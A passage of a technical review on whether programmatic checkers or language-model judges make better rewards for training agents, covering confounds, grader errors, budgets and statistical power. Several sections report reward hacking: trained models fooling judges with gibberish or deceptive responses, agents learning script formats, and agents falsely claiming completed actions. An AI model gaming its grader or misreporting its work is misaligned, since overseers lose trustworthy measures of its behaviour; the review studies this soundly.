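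The wider pool of problems is a confound if the claim is that judges provide a more accurate training signal. If the claim is that a judge lets developers train on problems they would otherwise have to discard, the wider pool is the benefit, and matching the problems would wrongly remove it. But then the checker arm should get a fair alternative for its rollouts, such as 400 more numerical problems, since those may be easy to find.

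RLLM provides decent evidence for the second claim. Its test used easily checked answers, which favors the checker's own training set, yet the agent improved more from the hard-to-verify problems. However, the two sets were equal in size and didn't overlap, so the experiment swapped one set for the other instead of combining them. A developer with both sets would use both, probably with code grading the problems it can and a judge grading the rest, and the study didn't test this combination. It also doesn't explain why the hard-to-verify problems helped more. They may have been closer to the agent's level, and the untrained model's success rate on each set would help to test this.

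### A judge as a second opinion

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of rewards, training Qwen2.5-7B on the same DeepScaleR problems with either a rule-based checker or a hybrid. In the hybrid, the rules grade first and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge checks only the answers they reject. This makes sense because more than 99% of the answers the rules accept are correct, but they also reject many correct ones.

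These rejections can hurt training with GRPO. Suppose three of eight solutions are correct, but the checker accepts only the one written in the same form as the reference. That solution gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other two correct ones get −0.38, the same as the five wrong ones. Training then teaches the model to copy a format and pushes it away from correct reasoning. If the judge also accepts the other two correct solutions, all three get +1.29.

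The hybrid-trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule-trained model, but took about 26% longer to train. On the general science collection, where the rules missed over half the correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and picking the best score favors lucky fluctuations, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller or larger.

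The hybrid reached only 55.6% with a judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the purpose. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision and recall on stored answers, but the model learned to fool it with a single symbol or gibberish, and training eventually collapsed, which the best-checkpoint score does not show.

### Exact match, F1 and a judge for search agents

Search agents usually train on factual questions with short reference answers, and three rewards are common.

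*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines **exact match** as a score of 1 if the answer equals one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. A program first standardizes both the answer and the references, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation.

**F1** gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, the reward is

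$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A judge reads the question, the reference answers and the agent's answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) prompts its judge to decide whether the agent's answer means the same as at least one reference.

Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, and the reference answer is "9 November 1989". The table shows the rewards that a judge that makes no mistakes gives to a group of four rollouts, and the GRPO advantages calculated from them.

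| Agent's answer | Exact match: reward → advantage | F1: reward → advantage | Judge: reward → advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1989 | 1 → +1.73 | 1 → +0.98 | 1 → +0.58 |
| November 9, 1989 | 0 → −0.58 | 1 → +0.98 | 1 → +0.58 |
| East Germany opened it on 9 November 1989 | 0 → −0.58 | 0.55 → −1.28 | 1 → +0.58 |
| 9 November 1988 | 0 → −0.58 | 0.67 → −0.68 | 0 → −1.73 |

Exact match gives two correct answers the same score as the wrong one. F1 gives the wrong year a higher score than a correct full sentence, because the sentence has more words that aren't in the reference.

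Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two string-based rewards on the same questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search a copy of Wikipedia and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks. They scored every agent with both measures:

| Training reward | Scored by exact match | Scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% |
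| F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% |

The agent trained on F1 did worse even when tested on F1. During training it answered less and less often, since a missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero. The third arm subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and 0.1 if it never answers. These penalties raised the exact-match score by 3.8 points without a judge. As with SWE-RM's penalty for unfinished runs, a small rule about how an attempt ends can raise scores as much as many published gains from a judge.

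### The same search agent with F1 or a judge

Xu and colleagues did not test a judged reward, but Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions, and the agent could search the live web and read pages over up to ten turns. One arm used F1 as the reward and the other used verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Everything else stayed the same, and each arm had three training runs. This is one of the closest experiments covered so far to a controlled comparison of programmatic and judged rewards for an agent.

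Wan and colleagues plot the scores of the two arms as curves and describe the judged agent as much better, but the paper's overall scores can't be used to measure that gap. The agent trained on F1 averaged 61.40% over ten benchmarks, and the team's best agent averaged 71.07%. The 9.67-point difference combines the effect of the judged reward with the effects of a different training algorithm, filtered training questions and more forgiving error handling at test time.

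The test somewhat favored the judged arm. The grader was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model from the same family as the training judge, and the two agreed on 97.62% of verdicts. The judged arm therefore trained on almost the same measure as the test, while the other arm trained on word overlap. The team had also used a third Gemini model to remove low-quality questions from the test, which may have left questions on which Gemini models agree. However, the researchers checked 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement. They also trained an agent with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as the judge and saw no clear difference, so the judged agent's lead probably doesn't depend on quirks that Gemini models share.

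The programmatic arm is the weaker part of the design. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, F1 without penalties was the worst of the three string-based rewards, and Wan and colleagues' setup also gives a missing answer the same zero as a completely wrong one. Some of the judge's lead may therefore come from problems with F1 that a stricter or slightly modified check would avoid. Adding one arm with exact match and another with F1 plus the two penalties would show how much of the lead remains against a better programmatic reward. Neither arm would need new questions, because every training question already has a reference answer.

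## Scripts, experts and judges as the measure of success

Wan and colleagues trained a search agent with one Gemini model as the judge and tested it with another, which somewhat favored the judged arm. Most comparisons instead favor the programmatic arm, because they grade the test with the same kind of checker that trained it, as SWE-RM did with unit tests.

Scripted checks make mistakes, and so do the judges that could replace them. In a comparison of two agents, the number of mistakes matters less than whether the grader makes them equally often for both.

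### Scripts against expert reviewers

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 dataset, contains 1,302 rollouts by web agents on five benchmarks, including WebArena. An expert reviewed each rollout and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The benchmarks also have their own scripts for checking success, so the dataset shows how often a script and an expert disagree about the same rollout.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, used the dataset to test WebJudge, a judge they had built. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them and the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. For three of the five benchmarks, they calculated each agent's success rate according to each grader. The scripts' rates differed from the experts' by 9.8 points on average, and WebJudge's by 5.9.

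The 5.9 applies only to the version of WebJudge that uses GPT-4o. With o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the same method was off by 10.5 points, which is worse than the scripts. The results on WebArena show what these averages consist of:

| Agent's model | Experts | Scripts | WebJudge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
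| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

The scripts scored every agent lower than the experts did, but the gap varied widely. Claude 3.7 lost 24 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost four, so Claude's 22-point lead over Qwen2.5-VL shrank to about one point. GPT-4o was nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL according to the experts but four points behind it according to the scripts, so a study that compared those two by script would have ranked them in the wrong order.

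The percentages fit 78 rollouts for each agent except Llama 3.3, which has 76. Xue and colleagues also report each grader's precision. Together, these figures let us work out how each grader treated the 119 successes and 191 failures:

| Grader | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 64 (54%) | 17 (9%) | 72 |
| WebJudge (GPT-4o) | 98 (82%) | 37 (19%) | 58 |
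| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 69 (58%) | 16 (8%) | 66 |

The scripts rejected nearly half of the successes and passed some failures. WebJudge with GPT-4o made about a fifth fewer mistakes than the scripts, but its success rates on WebArena were on average about half as far from the experts' (6.5 points against 12.2). Its mistakes partly cancel in a success rate, because each failure it passes offsets a success it rejects. A small gap in success rates therefore doesn't show that a grader is right about individual rollouts.

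These are small samples, and an expert can also misjudge a rollout. Both the 9.8 and the 5.9 depend on the AgentRewardBench labels, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

Xue and colleagues collected new labels for their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people graded each rollout, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge's success rates were closer to the human ones with o4-mini (an average gap of 3.8 points) than with GPT-4o (7.8 points), the reverse of the order on AgentRewardBench. The GPT-4o version overestimated the success rates of all six agents, and the o4-mini version underestimated them. Both also exaggerated the difference between the two best agents. Human graders put OpenAI's Operator five points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7, while the two versions put it 12 and 11 points ahead.

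### Reviews of newer agents and repaired scripts

Later work suggests that scripts still reject many successful runs by stronger agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and reviewed every run that the benchmark's evaluator had marked as a failure. They counted a run as a success only if the recorded state of the site or the final answer supported it, whatever the agent claimed.

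The agent had a limit of 15 or 25 steps. It kept a written memory of its progress in every setting, and in half of them it also got a guide with hints for navigating the site.

| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Passed after review | Share of successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | at most 84% |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | at most 80% |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | at most 75% |
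| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | at most 81% |

The last column is an upper limit because nobody reviewed the runs that the evaluator passed, some of which may have been failures. After the review, a tie at 15 steps became a three-task lead for the guide, and the guide's lead at 25 steps fell from eight tasks to six. Neither lead is statistically significant, and each setting had one run per task. Still, with the same model throughout, a different prompt was enough to change how many successes the evaluator missed.

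Typical causes were a correct answer in the wrong format and a correct change to the site that the final rule didn't detect. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the time by the fourth step but ended the run with invalid commands, and the evaluator recorded an error.

Some of these problems can be fixed. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks of the full benchmark, corrected misaligned checks, and replaced text searches with comparisons that account for the type of the answer. For tasks that change a site, the new checks inspect the stored data. Agents also have to answer in a fixed structure, which makes them less likely to lose credit for their phrasing. According to the project's documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, this structure prevents wrong rejections caused by parsing, and checking the stated operation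 as well as its outcome prevents some wrong passes.

### How OpenAI chose its 138 problems

The benchmark that SWE-RM used for its main result has similar flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI had run its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked the problems that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged.

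At least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- **Narrow tests (49 problems)** enforce details of the implementation that the description doesn't mention. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.
- **Wide tests (26 problems)** check for things the description doesn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
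- **Other flaws (7 problems)** fit neither description.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. Those were problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for a model to fail. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since problems with such tests are easy to pass and would rarely be among the 138.

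OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has seen a project's later code is therefore more likely to pass a narrow test. This is a smaller problem for a comparison of rewards than for a leaderboard, because two arms that start from the same model share these memories. However, 82 problems are more than five times the 15-task lead of SWE-RM's hybrid agent, so even a modest difference in how the agents handle flawed tests could matter.

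OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later found breaking issues in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### How errors turn into a gap

Let $S$ be an agent's true success rate, $a$ the share of its successes that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of its failures that the grader accepts. The measured success rate is then

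$$M = S \times a + (1 - S) \times b.$$

Suppose first that the grader treats two agents alike, so that $a$ and $b$ are the same for both. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$M_1 - M_2 = (a - b)(S_1 - S_2).$$

With the scripts' rates on WebArena, $a - b$ is about 0.45, so a true gap of ten points would be measured as 4.5 points. The agents would stay in the right order, but the study would need many more tasks to detect the difference. Errors that are equal across agents therefore make a tie between two rewards look more convincing than it is.

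Unequal errors can create a gap. Take an agent A that trained on the script and an agent B that trained on a judge, and assume for simplicity that the script never accepts a failure:

| | Agent A (script) | Agent B (judge) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 40% | 38% | 2.0 |
| Successes accepted | 95% | 80% | |
| Measured success | 38.0% | 30.4% | 7.6 |

If the script had accepted 80% of both agents' successes, the measured gap would have been 1.6 points. The other 6.0 points come from the 15-point difference in acceptance, applied to A's 40% of successes. Agent A would have matched B's score of 30.4% with a true success rate of only 32%. If the script also accepted 5% of each agent's failures, the scores would be 41.0% and 33.5%, and the gap would hardly change.

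More test tasks and training seeds would reduce the random error around 7.6 points, but they would not move the estimate toward the true gap of 2.0 points.

### Why training on the script raises the share it accepts

An acceptance rate of 80% is realistic for an agent that has never trained on the script, judging by GPT-5.5's results on WebArena-Lite. Training on the script can raise that rate without making the agent better at the task.

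Suppose a task asks for a driving time, and the script accepts only the form "3h 24min". Four of eight rollouts find the right time, but two of them write it as "3 hours 24 minutes". Training on the script's reward makes the accepted form more likely, and eventually the agent writes nearly every answer that way. Its measured success on this task rises from two in eight to about four in eight, even if it finds the right time no more often than before. The judge rewards both forms equally, so the agent trained on the judge's reward has no reason to change its format and keeps losing credit when the script scores the test.

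An agent can apply what it learns about format to new tasks, because scripts for different tasks use the same kinds of check. The scripts in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, use five kinds, including an exact match, a required phrase and a number, and WebArena's checks are similar. An agent that has learned to satisfy an exact match on the training tasks can do the same on unseen test tasks.

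Training can also raise $b$, the share of failures that the script accepts. If a check passes as soon as the agent opens the right page, the agent may learn to stop there. This may be one reason why the checker-trained agent in GUI-Genesis had a larger lead when scored by the checkers than when scored by human graders.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, provide more direct evidence from a simpler setting. They trained small chat models with GRPO on requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word count. The checker tests only the constraint, not whether the response answers the request. Averaged over five model configurations, training with the checker's reward raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%. Response quality, rated from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5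 to 3.0. On prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it after, quality fell by about two points. A study that used only the checker's score would have reported a large improvement. These are single responses to chat requests, so the effect could be smaller for agents whose checkers test the whole task.

Some of the gain in acceptance reflects a real skill. If a company's software can only read durations written as "3h 24min", an agent that learns to use that format has become more useful. In that case, the benchmark's designers should state the format in the task so that both agents know it.

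Final grading by a checker probably favors the arm trained with a checker, so a judged arm that ties with that arm may well be slightly better than it. The near-tie between judge and tests in SWE-RM could be such a case, although its judge had learned from test results.

### The same bias with a judge as grader

A judged arm gets the advantage when the final grader is close to the judge that gave the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from March 2026, set up an experiment in which one model, GPT-OSS-120B, plays both parts:

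1. GPT-OSS-120B, which they call the gold-standard judge, scores about 164,000 chat responses from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller judges learn to predict these scores. Some answer directly, and others first learn to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.
3. The smaller judges provide the reward for training three chat models with GRPO, on prompts that the judges didn't train on.
4. GPT-OSS-120B scores the trained chat models on 1,000 new prompts.

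The chat models trained with judges that answered directly got ever higher scores from their training judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, so reasoning judges were clearly the better reward by the experiment's own measure of success.

The researchers read the responses and found that the models had reached these scores by learning to deceive the gold-standard judge. In terms of the formula, the share of failures it accepted had become very large for these models. The training judges had learned both their verdicts and their reasoning from the model that did the final grading, so their similar weaknesses aren't surprising. Reasoning judges trained only on the scores, without the written reasoning, produced chat models that did badly under the gold-standard judge.

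Using a different model as the grader did not solve the problem. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose one of these deceptive models' responses over a baseline's about 90% of the time. The model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, ranked above Gemini 2.5. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which may partly explain the result.

The experiment has no checker arm and no agents, so it can't show how large this bias would be in a comparison of the two rewards. It does show that error rates measured on stored responses can be misleading. On stored responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly better (87.8, where 100 is perfect) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9). Yet the models trained with the directly answering judge scored far worse under the gold-standard judge than those trained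 with the reasoning judge. The audits of scripts and judges described above have the same limitation because, as far as the studies report, their agents had not trained on the grader under review. An agent that has trained on its grader will probably find more of the grader's mistakes.

Yoon and colleagues' October 2026 study contains a milder case. To protect response quality without a judge, their method, CALIF, adds a small bonus to the checker's reward if the original model assigns the response about the same probability with or without the constraint. They compared it with two arms that got the bonus from a judge instead. The judge's prompt was the same one GPT-5.6 Sol later used to rate the quality of the trained models' responses.

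| Starting model | Source of the bonus | Quality (1–10) | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 5.23 | 29.8% |
| | Starting model as judge | 4.64 | 28.1% |
| | Larger judge | 5.43 | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | CALIF | 4.95 | 43.3% |
| | Starting model as judge | 5.23 | 39.3% |
| | Larger judge | 5.32 | 41.0% |

The judged arms had higher quality scores than CALIF in three of four cases, which Yoon and colleagues note is expected when the reward uses the evaluation prompt. On nine other measures from three benchmarks with detailed rubrics, the arms with the larger judge beat CALIF in only three of 18 comparisons. The judged arms may really write somewhat better responses, since the rubrics cover other things as well. But taken alone, the quality column makes the judge look like the better choice, while the last column makes it look like the worse one. All these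 arms also kept the checker's reward, so the table compares two supplements to a checker rather than a judge with a checker.

### Should scripts remain the standard?

*TimeWarp* gives good reasons to keep scripts as the success measure: they are cheap, they always give the same result for the same rollout, and they don't depend on a company's model. It uses scripts for 229 of its 231 goals and a judge where success is subjective. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same rollouts with its randomness setting at zero, the success rates still had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on average and 1.8 at most. That is as large as some of the gaps between rewards in published comparisons. WebJudge with GPT-4o also needs a model call for every screenshot, and Operator's rollouts often have more than 100 screenshots.

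Scripts are also hard to mislead with false claims. For example, a script that looks up an order in a database isn't affected by what the agent says about the order. Xue and colleagues found that agents often claimed things in their final response that hadn't happened, and that the judge from WebVoyager, another web benchmark, often accepted these claims. With GPT-4o as the model, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 73.9% of rollouts, compared with 83.6% for WebJudge, which doesn't read the final response.

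A script's consistency doesn't make it accurate. If it wrongly rejects "3 hours 24 minutes", it will do so every time, so the error never averages out. An agent can't persuade a script to pass it, but it can learn the script's rules through training, as agents trained on programmatic rewards do in these comparisons.

Scripts also give repeatable results only if their environments can be reproduced. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a tool that gives agents access to the web, covers only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks, because the team couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need. Two studies that use the same scripts may therefore test different sets of tasks.

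A study could keep the script and correct its score. Solving the formula for true success gives

$$S = \frac{M - b}{a - b}.$$

To use this correction, researchers need separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each arm, so people have to check a sample of both agents' rollouts. Suppose they check 50 of agent B's successes and find that the script accepted 40 of them. The estimate of 80% then has a standard error of about 5.7 points, and the corrected success rate of 38% has a standard error of about 2.7 points from this source alone, which is too imprecise to measure a gap of two points. It would be safer for people to grade every test rollout from both arms without knowing which agent produced it. This is a reasonable amount of work for a typical test set. Gan and colleagues reviewed all 468 runs that the evaluator had marked as failures in their four settings.

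## What a controlled comparison requires

Blind human grading deals with a grader that favors one arm. A controlled comparison also has to remove the other confounds and include enough test tasks and training runs that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the arms. The published studies suggest seven requirements.

### 1. The same tasks

Every arm should train on the same list of tasks, and every task on the list should have a checker. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the tasks. In Meta's mathematics experiment, nearly two thirds of the judge's lead over the checker came from changing the training problems.

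Even with a shared task list, the agents may learn from different tasks, because a judge's false pass can produce an update on a task where the checker produces none. That difference is an effect of the reward, so it belongs in the result, but researchers should log the share of informative groups in each arm. If a team drops very easy or very hard tasks before training, it should measure difficulty once, with the checker and the starting model, and give every arm the same remaining tasks.

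This requirement excludes tasks without checkers. A team that wants to show that a judge makes more tasks usable for training can add an arm to test this, as long as it also keeps the matched judge arm.

### 2. The same environment and starting model

In GUI-Genesis, the fair comparison with the checker arm came from the extra arm that trained in the same synthetic apps with a judge.

The starting model can matter as much as the environment. *PRIOR* (2026), on training models to use tools, reports results for two versions of one 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that were fine-tuned on different data, then trained with the same reward and settings. They averaged 67.5% and 69.6% over three training runs each.

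The same logic applies to studies of training methods. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent to recover from failure. When a patch fails the tests, the agent starts over with that patch and the test output in its prompt. The study used the standard SWE-bench testing procedure for every agent, because designing a better checker would have changed the source of feedback along with the training method. A comparison of rewards should instead keep the training method fixed and vary the source of reward between arms.

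All arms should share even the small rules that penalize errors in an attempt. In FC-SWE, the trainer penalizes invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning regardless of test results, and both main arms share this penalty. When Liufu and colleagues removed it from one variant, the agent's success rate during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps.

The main expense is an environment whose state a program can read. GUI-Genesis's apps cost about 27 cents each to generate, but someone still has to find the ones with broken pages or checkers.

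### 3. Matched and reported budgets

"Equal budgets" can mean three things:

- **Equal rollouts:** each arm makes the same number of attempts.
- **Equal wall-clock time:** each arm trains for the same number of hours on the same hardware. A slow judge or a slow test suite then costs its arm some rollouts.
- **Equal total cost:** each arm spends the same money, including sandboxes (the isolated computers in which the agent works), agent compute, judge training, judge inference and the labor of writing checkers.

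FC-SWE shows how the arms of an experiment can end up with different rollout budgets. Its standard GRPO arm made 128 rollouts per update, while its recovery arm made up to 256 because each failure triggered a second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the recovery arm solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt and the standard arm 38.9%. In another arm, the agent retried after failures without seeing the failed patch or the test output, and it solved 40.4%. If we take these small gaps at face value, about half of the recovery arm's lead came from the extra attempts alone.

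The price of judge inference varies widely. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions using GRPO, with a language model as judge. Judging one run of 6,400 rollouts cost $0.99 with GPT-4o-mini and $18.42 with GPT-4o, and the cheaper judge produced a slightly better model. The run also needed 8 hours of H100 GPU time. Each rollout was a single answer, and a long agent rollout costs more to judge.

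In a hypothetical example, a team has 1,000 training tasks in office apps and 100 sandboxes. Its judge opens and inspects the agent's files, which keeps the sandbox busy for two more minutes.

| | Checker arm | Judge arm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 checkers at $5 each | $5,000 | – |
| Training the judge | – | $1,000 |
| Sandbox and agent compute per rollout | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Judging per rollout | – | $0.05 |
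| Time per rollout | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The checker arm makes 20,000 rollouts, which takes 20 hours and costs $9,000. Suppose it reaches 50% success on the test, and the judge arm reaches 46% after 15,000 rollouts, 48% after 20,000 and 51% after 32,000.

| Budget matched on | Checker's rollouts | Judge's rollouts | Checker's success | Judge's success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 48% | Checker ahead by 2 points |
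| Time (20 hours) | 20,000 | 15,000 | 50% | 46% | Checker ahead by 4 points |
| Total cost ($9,000) | 20,000 | 32,000 | 50% | 51% | Judge ahead by 1 point |

The judge wins the last comparison only because checkers are expensive in this example. SCALECUA's pipeline produces a task and its checker together for about $1. At that price per checker, the checker arm would cost $5,000. An equal budget would cover only 16,000 rollouts in the judge arm, and the checker would lead on all three definitions. In software repair, the tests often exist already, so checkers take almost no labor.

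Studies should report one-off costs and costs per rollout separately, so that developers can put in their own prices. Testing each agent at several points in training also lets readers make all three comparisons from the same runs. The checkers for the test tasks are a cost of the study and don't belong in either arm's budget.

### 4. No judge overlap

The judge shouldn't have learned anything about the tasks on which the agent trains or is tested. This calls for the three-way split suggested for VeriCUA, with one set of tasks for training, prompting and selecting the judge, another for training the agent, and a third for the final test.

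Splitting training and test tasks by repository, app or template is safer than splitting them by single task, because bugs in the same repository can have a lot in common. FC-SWE's training tasks come from ten repositories, none of which appears in SWE-bench Verified.

Using test results to choose a saved version of an agent or a setting can undo a good data split. Liufu and colleagues chose which saved version of their agent to report partly by its results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they used for their headline numbers. Liu and colleagues were more careful in choosing how far two judges' scores could differ before they ignored a rollout. For the science questions, they chose this threshold on half of the benchmark and reported results on the other half.

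A three-way split leaves fewer tasks for each purpose, and the test set suffers most, since its size limits what the study can detect.

### 5. A success measure independent of both rewards

The final grader should not be the training checker, the training judge, or a grader closely related to that judge, because an agent learns what its training grader accepts.

Liu and colleagues have direct evidence of this for judges. GPT-4o-mini, which had been the training judge for some of the models, graded the models' medical answers. GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, then graded the same saved answers.

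| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

The two models trained with GPT judges lost the most. The GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek judges looked equally good when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, but the model trained with DeepSeek led by more than two points when the grader was independent.

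Blind human grading is the best available way to evaluate agents. If people can't grade every rollout, they can grade a random sample from each arm to check whether the scripts accept the same share of successes from both. At six minutes per rollout, two people who each grade 1,000 rollouts need 200 hours in total.

### 6. Several training seeds and a paired test

Even with every confound removed, agents trained with two equally good rewards can score differently by chance. The scores depend on which test tasks are chosen and on randomness in training and in each attempt.

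**Test tasks.** Suppose two agents each attempt 280 tasks, as in VeriCUA, and each solves about 45%. The standard error of each success rate is √(0.45 × 0.55/280), or about 3.0 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points, so a three-point gap could easily arise by chance.

Power is the probability that a study detects a gap that really exists. Researchers usually want 80% power with a test at the 5% significance level, which requires a true gap of about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). With 280 tasks, that is 11.8 points. To detect a gap $\Delta$ of three points between agents with a success rate $p$ of about 45%, each arm needs

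$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.495}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}300 \text{ tasks.}$$

**Pairing.** This calculation is too pessimistic if both agents attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail don't help show which agent is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solves, and checks whether one agent wins more of them than expected by chance.

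The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the agents disagree. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares the software that surrounds a coding model, two runs of the same setup disagreed on a median of 13% of 45 hard tasks, and runs with different models on 26%. Two agents trained from one model with different rewards probably disagree at a rate between these. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, a paired test needs about 1,700 tasks to detect a three-point gap, compared with 4,300 without pairing.

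Small test sets may also produce too few disagreements for any lead to be significant. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that the exact version of McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them favor the same agent. With five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A lead of fewer than six tasks on GUI-Genesis's 149 tasks therefore couldn't be significant, and the lead in its abstract was two tasks. SWE-RM's 15-task lead on 500 tasks would be significant only if the two agents disagreed on about 50 tasks (10%) or fewer, and reruns of a single setup disagreed more often than that.

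**Repeated attempts.** Running each agent several times on each task averages out the luck of single attempts, but it can't remove the real differences between the agents from task to task. If the agents disagree on 20% of tasks and luck accounts for 13 points of that, then with $k$ attempts per task the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 + 0.13/k}{n}}.$$

With 280 tasks, running four attempts per task instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 7.5 to 5.4 points, and more attempts can't reduce it below 4.4. Running the same 1,120 attempts on 1,120 different tasks would reduce it to 3.7 points. New tasks are therefore a better use of test compute than repeats, if a team can get them. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) uses a similar formula for paired comparisons and also compares new tasks with repeated runs.

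Tasks that share material can make a test set effectively smaller than it looks. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 tasks for coding agents in a game engine, built on 11 game files. Treating the game files, instead of the tasks, as the independent units raised standard errors by only 6%. Even so, the smallest detectable gap for a typical pair of models was 9.2 points.

**Training seeds.** Repeated attempts by one trained agent measure that agent more precisely, but a claim about a reward concerns all the agents that training with it could have produced. The word "seed" can refer to either training or decoding. Liufu and colleagues average over three seeds and state that these are decoding seeds, so each result comes from one trained agent tested three times.

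Several recent studies repeated training three times and measured the spread:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on code generation, found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion.
- *DAGent* (2026), on search agents, found standard deviations below 1.6 points, and the better of its two training methods stayed ahead with every seed.
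- *WinDOM* (2026), on locating elements on a screen, found a range of 0.4 to 0.9 points between the best and worst run.
- In *PRIOR*, the standard deviation was 0.19 points in one arm and 1.08 in the other.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs of a coding agent, whose standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.0 points. Most of this seems to come from the test, because scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks.

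A reasonable guess for the variation between seeds is about one point for a stable training method. That is probably a little high, since these figures include some test noise, but it is still as large as many published gaps between rewards. In *QLPO* (2026), two training methods differed in accuracy by 0.3 and 0.4 points on two models, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reports cases in which different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was better.

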